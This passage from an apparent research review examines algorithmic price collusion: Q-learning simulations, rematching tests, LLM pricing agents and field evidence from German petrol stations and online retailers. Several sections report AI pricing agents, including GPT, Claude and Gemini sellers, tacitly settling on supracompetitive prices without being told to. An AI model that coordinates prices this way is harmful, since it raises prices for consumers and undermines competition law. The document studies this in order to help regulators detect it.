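Calvano and colleagues tested what happens when only the rival is unfamiliar. They paired each converged algorithm with a partner from another session and let both continue to learn without random exploration. The average profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then recovered to somewhat below its old level in roughly 40,000 periods, less than a tenth of the original learning time. Calvano and colleagues conclude that offline learning "may not be completely useless after all". But at one price an hour, 40,000 periods take 4.6 years, and den Boer and colleagues reply that this is still far longer than the 165 periods that matter at the experiment's discount factor.

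Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, tested whether pricing algorithms still collude in the market if they stop learning before they enter it. They trained 250 pairs of Q-learning algorithms at each of eight cost levels, with 20 prices to choose from. Training took more than two million periods on average and produced profit gains of 70 to 87 percent. They then paired algorithms from different training runs that differed only in their random number sequences. With learning switched off, the profit gain fell to about zero and stayed there however long the new pairs played. When the algorithms could learn again, collusion largely returned, but so slowly that Eschenbaum and colleagues doubt firms could wait for it.

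In another test, the new rival also had different costs from the training partner. To make the test as easy as possible, Eschenbaum and colleagues adjusted product quality along with cost. This kept competitive and monopoly profits the same, so the algorithms only had to shift their prices. The profit gain was still 72 percent lower on average than in training, and most of what remained went to the seller with the lower costs.

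Eschenbaum and colleagues blame overfitting, meaning the algorithms had adapted to one partner's particular behavior. Two pairs may settle on the same high price but return to it through different sequences of prices after a disturbance. If one algorithm from each pair meets the other, neither responds as its new partner's strategy requires, and the two can end up at prices that neither pair had charged before.

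Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that when each algorithm's only input was its own last price, it learned simpler strategies, and at the higher cost levels its prices stayed high against new partners too. They call this robust collusion, but it does not meet Harrington's definition, because an algorithm that does not receive its rival's price cannot punish a price cut. A rival with better software could undercut it indefinitely. Eschenbaum and colleagues suggest that competition authorities should watch for firms that coordinate the design of their algorithms, which could include buying them from the same supplier. A supplier that trained both sellers' algorithms together would avoid the rematching problem.

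### What the trained strategies deter

The October 2026 audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the rematching test on the original list of 15 prices. They drew 2,000 random matches from their 1,024 trained pairs, switched learning off, and measured price instead of profit. The average price fell from about 1.78 to 1.53, or from 0.669 to 0.134 on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Two sellers who both charged 1.53 would have a profit gain of about 22 percent, close to the 20 percent that Calvano and colleagues saw just after rematching. Matches between algorithms whose old pairs had settled on the same price did no better, so disagreement over which price to charge did not cause the drop.

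The algorithms also did badly against nine simple scripted opponents, with an average score of 0.155 on the price scale and only 0.22 against a rival that always charged the monopoly price. Within four periods, 77 percent of the 2,048 algorithms had undercut the scripted rival that punishes forever.

The table can hold a proper punishment strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two by hand in a table of the same size, one that punished for as long as the rival's price stayed low and one that punished forever, and both worked as intended. They attribute the algorithms' failure to learn such strategies to the way exploration fades. As the sellers try fewer random prices, they visit only a few states around their usual prices, so the cells for other states keep their starting values or reflect only a few early visits. When the algorithm faces a new rival, it reaches those other states and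 sets its prices from these values.

They compared the trained pairs with pairs whose tables contained random numbers. After a forced price cut, the untrained pairs also returned to their earlier prices 70 percent of the time, though they took 14 periods on average, compared with 5 for the trained pairs. This is further evidence that returning to earlier prices proves little.

The audit also helps explain why its average missed gain of 17.5 percent is so far above the 0.2 percent in the 2020 study. A seller that was forced to cut its price for one period and then returned to its old strategy earned an extra 0.035 immediately but lost 0.208 in discounted later profit. The 17.5 percent is instead the gain from a complete plan, including what to charge during and after the rival's response. Only 124 of the 2,048 algorithms were already playing such a plan. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the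 2020 study's 0.2 percent as only the gain from changing one price and then continuing as before.

When five pairs were retrained under the original stopping rule, the best plan still gained 10.4 percent, so shorter training does not fully explain the result either. Five pairs are a small sample, and a partner that continued to learn might eventually stop the exploitation. Even so, the audit makes it doubtful that firms could rely on punishments learned in a simulator, especially against a rival that had studied their software.

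### Choosing a strategy for three months

These tests fix both the strategy and the way it changes after deployment. A real firm could train many algorithms, keep the most promising and decide how fast it should adapt to a new rival. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, studied that choice in the standard test market. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learning algorithms and sorted the resulting strategies by how well each did with its training partner and against a rival that played the best reply to it:

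- **Less colluding** strategies earned relatively little with their training partners.
- **Colluding** strategies earned a lot with their partners but were easy to exploit.
- **Robust colluding** strategies did well in both tests.

Each firm picked one of these groups and a learning rate of 0.5, 0.05 or 0.005, or started from a random table. It then competed for 10,000 rounds against a rival from a different training run. Luo and colleagues equate this with about three months of price changes every 15 minutes. Profits counted throughout the contest, so any profit lost while adapting reduced a firm's result. The researchers looked for equilibria among the firms' choices.

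When both firms had costs of 1, both choosing a colluding strategy and the fastest learning rate was an equilibrium, with a profit gain of about 70 percent. In another equilibrium, firms mixed this choice with robust strategies, and the profit gain was about 50 percent. So trained algorithms can recover high prices within months if they adapt quickly. Pairs that had trained together reached a profit gain of over 80 percent with little or no adaptation. Luo and colleagues suggest this difference could help authorities recognise coordination before deployment.

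Collusion depended on what the firms expected of each other, which Luo and colleagues varied through the algorithms' initial profit estimates. High estimates match the profits from collusion, so an algorithm that earns less tries other prices. Lower estimates reflect a more pessimistic view of the rival. When firms could also choose the estimates, they chose robust strategies with lower ones, and profits fell. Limiting the contest to 3,000 rounds, about a month, also led firms to choose robust strategies and reduced collusion, because they had less time to recover from a bad start.

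Unequal costs had the strongest effect. When one seller's cost was 1 and the other's was 0.8, the low-cost seller mostly chose a less collusive strategy and hardly adapted it. The other seller chose mainly robust strategies, and high prices did not last. In the 2020 experiment, sellers who could not choose their software had kept a profit gain of 76 percent, even with much more unequal costs.

This is the best evidence so far that offline training could make collusion both quick and worthwhile for each firm. It partly answers den Boer and colleagues' complaint that nobody had shown why a firm would choose a colluding algorithm. But the menu of algorithms was short and did not include Exp3, which had beaten Q-learning in their own contest. Luo and colleagues also found no credible threats (punishments that it would be in the punisher's own interest to carry out) among the trained pairs.

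The setting was also favourable, since the simulator's costs and demand were exactly right and each firm knew the other's cost. Sales had no random variation, which matters a great deal because the 70 percent result relied on a fast learning rate. When profits are noisy, an estimate made at a learning rate of 0.5 is only as precise as an average of three results, compared with 12 at the usual 0.15. A seller would have to adapt more slowly or collect more sales in each period, and either would take much of the three months.

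### Language models as sellers

A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text. It starts with general knowledge of prices, competition and price wars, so it does not have to discover by accident that two sellers can both charge more. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested this in 2024 with two sellers run by OpenAI's GPT-4 in the standard test market. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they first checked which models could find a good price as the only seller, and chose GPT-4 on that basis.

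In each of 300 periods, the model read the recent prices and its own sales and profits, set a price, and wrote short notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention coordination. Lee (2026) reports in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that such agents reached supracompetitive prices within a few dozen periods. Small changes to the instructions' wording altered how far prices rose, and the models' notes often included concerns about price wars.

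The original models were no longer available, and Luo and colleagues could not reproduce this result with newer ones. With similar instructions and no record of earlier games, GPT-5-mini charged the competitive price from most starting points. It did much better when given a record of earlier games against a cooperative opponent. In 50 rounds with four possible prices, two versions with such records earned close to the monopoly profit, both against copies of themselves and against each other. One of them could also restore high prices after a long period of competition by repeatedly charging a high price until its rival followed. Adding past games to a language model's instructions can therefore serve as offline training.

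Prices also depend on the choice of model. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, two agents instructed to be patient raised prices by 22 percent when they used DeepSeek-R1 and by 57 percent when they used GPT-5-mini. In the standard test market, the monopoly price is 31 percent above the competitive one, so a 57 percent increase would go well past the most profitable price. A simple instruction to avoid collusion, which would have no effect on a Q-learning algorithm, led two patient agents to set prices 29 percent below the competitive level.

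### Four models in one market

In most of these tests, every seller used the same model. Lee put four sellers in the standard test market, where the competitive price is then 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05, and varied which models ran them. The models were cheap ones from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, set to use as little reasoning as each provider allowed. Lee tested 11 market compositions: each model alone, every pairing with two sellers per model, and all four together. Lee ran each composition 20 times for 200 periods and took the results from the last 50 periods of each run. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50 periods.

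| Models in the market | Profit gain | Average for the same models in separate markets | Average price | Settled runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 79% | – | 1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini | 72% | – | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 24% | – | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT | −15% | – | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 76% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 48% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 35% | 29% | 2.06 | 1 |
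| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 52% | 1.56 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | −4% | 32% | 1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −11% | 4% | 1.55 | 2 |
| All four | 2% | 40% | 1.41 | 5 |

The Claude and Gemini markets had higher profit gains than the four Q-learning algorithms in the 2020 study, which had a gain of 56 percent. They also reached those gains much sooner. Claude sellers agreed on a price within 10 to 15 periods, or about two weeks at one price a day.

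In most runs, the GPT sellers' prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying, so GPT's negative score does not mean that its sellers competed. Luo and colleagues found that GPT-5-nano, the same model Lee used, mostly went straight to the competitive price. Their sellers chose among four prices, none above the monopoly price, while Lee's could charge anything from 0 to 5. Lee concludes that collusion is a property of the model, but this contrast suggests that it also depends on the market.

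Mixing models did not reduce collusion in general. The average profit gain was 31 percent in mixed markets and 40 percent in single-model markets, and the difference was not statistically significant. Only the market with all four models was clearly less collusive than the average single-model market. The effects of individual pairings were uncertain, and the effect of pairing Gemini with GPT changed direction between two batches of runs. Much depended on the opening prices. Gemini sellers always opened at 3.00 and Claude sellers at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, and most sellers stopped responding to each other, so markets with Gemini tended to settle at higher prices.

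The sellers that kept prices high profited less than their lower-priced rivals. When Gemini shared a market with DeepSeek, it charged 1.85 on average while DeepSeek charged 1.79, and its profit gain was 59 percent compared with DeepSeek's 87 percent. After the first 30 periods, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only 22 percent of the time, and Claude did so 18 percent of the time. High prices here depend more on sellers' reluctance to change their prices than on punishing undercuts, so few of these markets would clearly meet Harrington's definition of collusion.

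### What language models still have to learn

Language models remove the delay from learning a strategy by trial and error. They don't need a table or hundreds of thousands of random prices, and they can move to a high price together without waiting for both to try it by chance. Each period must still last long enough for customers to respond, but almost any shop could wait 15 or 30 periods.

Sellers that use language models still need to learn what customers will pay. In four of the 20 runs with only Gemini, all the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00, where each earned 0.034 per period, less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the models called this a stable cooperative equilibrium. A seller that cut its price to 1.80 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned 0.54, about 16 times as much, but none of them found this out in 200 periods.

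Neither Lee's market nor that of Luo and colleagues has random demand, so the effect of noise on these sellers is uncertain. Because they see each other's prices, noise could not hide a price cut, but it would make their sales vary randomly. With 100 shoppers per period, a seller at the monopoly price in Lee's market would sell to 19 of them on average, typically plus or minus four. This might disturb language models less than Q-learning, since they seem to rely less on their own profits to choose a price. But they would need as many shoppers as any other seller to find the most profitable price. About ten shoppers at each price would reveal the mistake at 3.00, while choosing between 1.9250 and 1.4729 in the two-seller market would still take about 4,000 in total.

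## What data from real markets show

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Since 2013, every station has had to report each price change to a public register within a minute, and apps and websites pass the prices on to drivers. Pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that profit margins rose after stations adopted it, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software.

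### Working out which stations used software

Stations do not disclose what software they use, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. In a 2021 version of the study, Assad and colleagues followed 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. They measured how often each station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it reacted when a rival changed its price. The test then worked as follows:

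1. For one station and one measure, they calculated how much better the data fit a sudden change in a particular week than no change at all.
2. They repeated this for every week in a long window around the software's arrival and kept the week with the best fit.
3. If the best weeks for at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter.

The test identified 3,323 adopters, more than half of which changed their behaviour in the spring or summer of 2017. Among stations with a break in the number of daily price changes, the average rose from six to nine. Where reaction times shifted, they fell from 64 minutes to 54. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary of the final study by two of its authors, describes a revised test that replaced the size of price changes with the station's sensitivity to oil prices and to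 local weather. The revised test classed about 20 percent of stations as adopters.

An "adopter" is a station whose pricing suddenly became faster or more responsive. The timing makes new software a plausible cause, but a new manager or a simple rule for following rivals' prices could produce the same change.

Before 2017, adopters were already in denser areas and had more competitors than other stations, so a plain comparison of margins could mislead. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of other stations in its brand that had adopted. Brand headquarters often pay for part of the equipment and training, and they are unlikely to base a national decision on conditions at one station. This method would still give a wrong estimate if a brand changed its general pricing policy when it introduced the software.

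### Margins when one or both stations adopt

The margin is the pump price without value-added tax, minus the regional wholesale price. It averaged 8.3 cents per litre. The table gives the 2021 estimates of how adoption changed the margin, with 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors. A local market is a postcode area.

| Stations compared | Change in margin (cents per litre) | 95 percent interval |
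|---|---|---|
| All adopters | +0.8 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| Adopters without a local competitor | +0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 |
| Adopters with local competitors | +0.9 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| Two-station markets, one adopted | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
| Two-station markets, both adopted | +3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |

The 3.2-cent increase amounts to 38 percent. Clark and Ershov report that, in the final version of the study, adoption raised a station's margin by about 15 percent, and margins in markets with two or three stations rose by almost 40 percent if every station adopted.

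If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand or wholesale prices better, stations without competitors should have benefited too. Assad and colleagues therefore conclude that it raised margins by weakening competition. In the 2021 figures, the gap between 0.3 and 0.9 cents is too small to establish this, so the two-station markets provide the stronger evidence. But both stations adopted the software in only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 such markets. The increase in margins could plausibly be between 10 and 66 percent, so the data support a rise much better than they support any particular size.

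### The delay before margins rose

In two-station markets, margins were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms, 1.2 cents higher in the next six, and 3.9 cents higher after that. Only the last figure is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Assad and colleagues conclude that margins began to rise after about a year, but the estimates are also consistent with a gradual rise from the start.

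They interpret the delay as time the algorithms needed to learn collusive strategies. As support, they cite the 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues, in which profits hardly changed for 500,000 periods. They equate this with at least a year if a period lasts a few minutes. But a station would need a new period about every minute to get through 500,000 in a year. At nine price changes a day, a station makes 3,285 changes a year, fewer than the number of cells in that experiment's Q-learning table.

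The table below uses this frequency to convert the simulated learning times into calendar time. An algorithm could also learn from decisions to leave a price unchanged, so the last column gives the times for one that reviews its price every five minutes.

| Simulated process | Periods | At nine price changes a day | At one decision every five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning until convergence | 850,000 | 259 years | 8 years |
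| Frick's soft actor-critic | 50,000 | 15 years | 174 days |
| Trained Q-learners adapting to a new rival | 40,000 | 12 years | 139 days |
| PPO reaching high prices | 5,000 | 18 months | 17 days |

Ordinary Q-learning at a single station cannot explain a delay of about a year. PPO comes closest to matching the delay at the observed frequency, but in simulations it charged high prices whatever its rival did, whereas the German stations became more responsive to rivals' price cuts. Frick's algorithm would be fast enough only if it learned from frequent price reviews, but each review would add little information about demand because few customers arrive in any five minutes.

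Software could learn faster by combining data from many stations. A brand with 900 stations using the same program would make 850,000 price changes in 105 days. The combined data would help the program learn how drivers respond to prices, but would be less useful for learning how a particular rival responds, since the stations face different rivals.

Prior training could also have saved time. According to Clark and Ershov, software suppliers say their algorithms train on past prices, sales and costs before they start, then keep learning from new results. A station's past data, however, mostly show how rivals behaved before they had the software. The algorithm could learn how another algorithm responds only after both stations had adopted the software, which would fit a slow rise starting then. But trained Q-learners would still adapt too slowly at the observed frequency of price changes (see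 the table).

### Matching a rival's price cuts

Some of the change in behaviour requires no learning. In markets where both stations had adopted, the probability that a station answered a rival's price cut with its own cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points. Responses to price increases showed no such rise. When a rival responds this quickly, a station that cuts its price can attract extra customers for only a few minutes before both stations are selling at a lower margin. A rule that matches every cut would have this effect as soon as a station started using it.

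The matching became more common over time, which a fixed rule would not explain. The probability was 6 percentage points higher in the first six months, 8 points higher in the next six and 23 points higher after a year. The algorithms may have been learning, or managers may have gradually changed the settings. The 23-point estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from about 3 to 43 points, so the increase over time may be smaller than it looks.

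Undercutting also became rarer. In markets without adopters, the station that was usually more expensive charged less than its rival on about 10 percent of days. Assad and colleagues estimate that this share fell by 13 percentage points when both stations adopted. A share of 10 percent can't fall by that much, so this estimate is also rough, but it suggests that undercutting largely stopped.

Matching a price cut does not prove that a station was punishing its rival. In his critical review, Dorner points out that sellers in most competitive markets also lower their prices when a rival does, because that is the most profitable response. He considers a response strong evidence of tacit collusion only if it costs the seller money in the short term. The German data contain prices but not sales volumes, so researchers cannot tell whether a station lost profit by matching a cut.

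Managers could also have caused the delay by changing the software's goals or minimum prices as they saw how rivals reacted. Assad and colleagues cite a supplier's statement that 80 to 90 percent of station owners do not customise or interfere with the software. This makes constant local adjustment unlikely, but headquarters or the supplier could still have made such changes.

### How long people take to coordinate

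Petrol retailers have also learned to coordinate without such software, and it took them longer. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) uses 15 years of prices from every station in one city. The dominant retailers led price increases and ran price experiments that gave the other firms an obvious pattern to follow. Over about three years, this moved the market to coordinated prices and higher margins.

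In *Learning to coordinate*, a discussion of an earlier draft, Rahman (2016) notes that the leading firm in Perth, Australia, moved a day ahead of the others, under the threat of a price war. Margins grew by as much as 75 percent, and the pricing pattern then remained very stable for five years.

*Negotiating Coordination* describes an even slower case in Melbourne, where petrol retailers took five years to move from one collusive pricing pattern to another, communicating only through their prices. Repeated price wars punished firms that broke the pattern and showed each firm what the others would accept. Margins eventually rose by 30 percent, and the case led to federal antitrust proceedings. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* adds that six major retailers shared price data through a private platform.

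A slow rise in margins is therefore not a distinctive sign of machine learning. Assad and colleagues note that the vitamin cartels of the 1990s, whose members could talk to each other, needed several years to raise prices. The human cases also show that coordination can take far fewer than 850,000 attempts, since three years of daily prices allow only about 1,100. The Perth retailers could choose experiments that their rivals would understand, instead of trying prices at random as Q-learning does.

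### Simple repricing rules on Amazon

Pricing software can raise prices without learning, but it can also lower them. Many Amazon sellers use repricing tools that apply a fixed rule, such as charging slightly less than the cheapest rival. Leon Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* found that sellers who began using these tools cut their prices by 16.9 percent, and that market prices fell by 9.7 percent.

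Suppliers of the tools then developed "resetting" strategies to escape such price wars. A resetting rule regularly raises the seller's price to get rivals to raise theirs, and a rival whose software always undercuts by a small amount will do so. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, resetting eventually raised both rivals' prices and market prices by 11.4 percent. If a product's price first fell by the average amount and then rose by this much, it would end up almost exactly where it began.

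Such a cycle can earn merchants most of the monopoly profit. In a simple example, two merchants sell the same item, which costs them nothing, and take turns setting whole-number prices. Customers buy only from the cheaper merchant, and they buy 20 − p units at price p, so the monopoly price is 10. One merchant always undercuts the other by 1. The other also undercuts by 1, but jumps back to 16 when it would otherwise have to charge 4. The lower price then falls from 15 to 5, stays there for one more turn, and returns to 15. Over the cycle, it averages 9.6, and the merchants together earn 89 percent of the monopoly profit.

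Neither rule includes any punishment. The merchant that resets earns only 43 percent of the combined profit, but this is still much more than it would earn in a price war that drives the price down to cost. Musolff's model likewise predicts that the average price over a cycle will be the monopoly price. It also predicts that such cycles, which were still relatively rare in the data, could become much more common even if the available software stays the same.

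### Sellers that reprice at different speeds

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, found a different way fast software can raise prices. They collected hourly prices of allergy medicines from the five largest online retailers in that category. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10 percent more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30 percent more.

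Brown and MacKay argue that the gap exists because the slow seller cannot win a price war. Whenever the slow seller changes its price, the fast seller can respond before the slow seller can change it again, so the slow seller has less to gain from a low price.

The linear market of Hansen and colleagues, in which costs are zero and the competitive price is 0.40, illustrates this:

1. If the slow seller charges p, the fast seller's most profitable response is 0.267 + p/3.
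2. The slow seller takes this response into account and earns the most by charging 0.457.
3. The fast seller responds with 0.419.

Both prices are above 0.40, and the slow seller's is 9 percent higher than its rival's. The slow seller earns 0.146 and the fast one 0.158, compared with 0.144 each under simultaneous pricing, so both gain although neither colludes or punishes the other. Brown and MacKay fitted their model to the allergy market and estimated that the differences in technology raised average prices by 5 percent and profits by 10 percent.

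A difference in pricing speed does not explain the German petrol market well. It should have raised margins even when only one of two stations adopted a pricing algorithm, but Assad and colleagues found no such increase. Brown and MacKay also show that prices can rise when both sellers use rules that respond to each other's prices, even if the rules contain no punishment. They note that either this or collusion could explain the German results.

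The German data include about 390 two-station markets in which only one station adopted the software. If the other station set its prices by hand, these markets also offer a rare comparison between software and people. In laboratory experiments by Cary Deck and Bart Wilson, cited by Brown and MacKay, participants who used automatic price matching earned more than those who set prices manually. The petrol data do not show a similar advantage, since neither the market's average margin nor the margin of the station without software changed significantly.

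Heavy use of algorithms is not always associated with higher prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) studied sellers who also bid for advertising and found that the association between algorithm use and price became weaker or more negative as customers' search costs rose.

### Reinforcement learning with real customers

None of these market studies establishes that the sellers used reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning. The Chinese company Alibaba used it in a field experiment that began in July 2018 on its shopping site Tmall. *Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiment, in which algorithms priced thousands of products over several months. One application marked down luxury goods until they sold out, and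 another set the regular prices of everyday consumer goods. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that there were 500 luxury items.

Liu and colleagues tested deep Q-networks, which chose from a list of price ranges, and an actor-critic method, which could choose an exact price. Both set one price a day for each product, because more frequent changes would have left less time to observe their effects and might have harmed the product's image. Prices had to stay between the product's lowest and highest over a past period, so the algorithms could not learn whether a much higher price would be more profitable.

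Liu and colleagues first trained the algorithms on records of what human specialists and older pricing rules had done. They had no realistic simulator, and letting untrained algorithms set real prices was risky because even a slightly wrong price could quickly lose a lot of money. Each record contained the product's situation (including past sales, the number of visitors, and information about similar products), the price, the result, and the situation that followed.

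Random variation in the number of people who visited a product's page was large enough to hide the effect of price on revenue. Liu and colleagues therefore rewarded the algorithm for revenue per visitor. This corrects for changes in the number of visitors, but what each visitor decides to buy still varies randomly.

For everyday goods, even revenue per visitor fluctuated for reasons unrelated to price. Over 90 days, the correlation between revenue per visitor and the price level was −0.57 for luxury goods and only 0.15 for everyday goods. The researchers then rewarded the algorithm for the change in revenue per visitor since an earlier day. They report that this let the algorithm converge when it might not have with the simpler reward.

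The algorithms significantly outperformed specialists who set prices by hand, and those that could choose exact prices did better than those that had to pick from a list. Liu and colleagues compared groups of similar products because they considered it illegal to show customers different prices for the same product at the same time.

The trial shows that reinforcement learning can work in a noisy market with only one price a day if it has past data to learn from. A firm with many products also has an advantage that the simulations leave out, because one network can learn from all of them. With 2,000 products, it would collect 730,000 days of experience in a year, 365 from each. But the trial provides no evidence about collusion, because it compared the algorithms with Alibaba's specialists and did not test whether rival sellers responded.

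More recent deployments are larger but leave the same gap. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026) reports 23 tests covering 6.2 million articles, after which a retailer let its algorithm make most of the automated pricing decisions for sales campaigns. In *Learning Deployable Causal Action Geometry under Temporal Non-Stationarity* (2026), a system that had learned how customers respond to prices ran on about 280,000 items for 26 days and raised the number of purchases by 1.7 percent. The reported tests don't show that either result depends on reinforcement learning.

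Pinterest has used reinforcement learning for a related task, adjusting the software that bids for advertising space on behalf of its customers. *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (2026) reports that this reduced the cost per click by 0.25 percent in a seven-day test, while revenue stayed about the same.

These tests lasted between four days and four weeks. They can show whether new software helps the firm that uses it, but they are too short to detect a change like the one in Germany, where margins took about a year to rise.

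### Unknown software and unobserved learning

No dataset yet shows which algorithm each competing firm runs. Even for the German petrol market, sources disagree about whether stations used software from a2i Systems, a Danish supplier. A German trade magazine reported in 2017 that the software was available there, and Harrington (2024) writes that stations adopted it widely. But a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in Germany.

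It is also unclear whether a2i's software could learn to collude. According to a published description, it collects data on prices, sales and traffic, predicts results with a neural network, and sets prices to meet the station's goals. The description does not mention Q-learning or deliberate experiments. Assad and colleagues think the software's method resembles passive learning, in which a program adapts to rivals' past behavior. Such a program cannot reach a collusive equilibrium if it considers only current profit, but it might if it plans a sequence of prices.

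No dataset shows that an algorithm learned to punish price cuts, either. Researchers would need to see how a program responded to cuts when a firm first installed it and how those responses changed with experience. They cannot use price records alone to distinguish learned punishment from a matching rule that a programmer wrote or a manager switched on. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities survey which pricing software petrol stations use and test suspect programs in simulated markets. With access to the programs, an authority could force a price cut and observe the response, as Calvano and colleagues did with their own algorithms.
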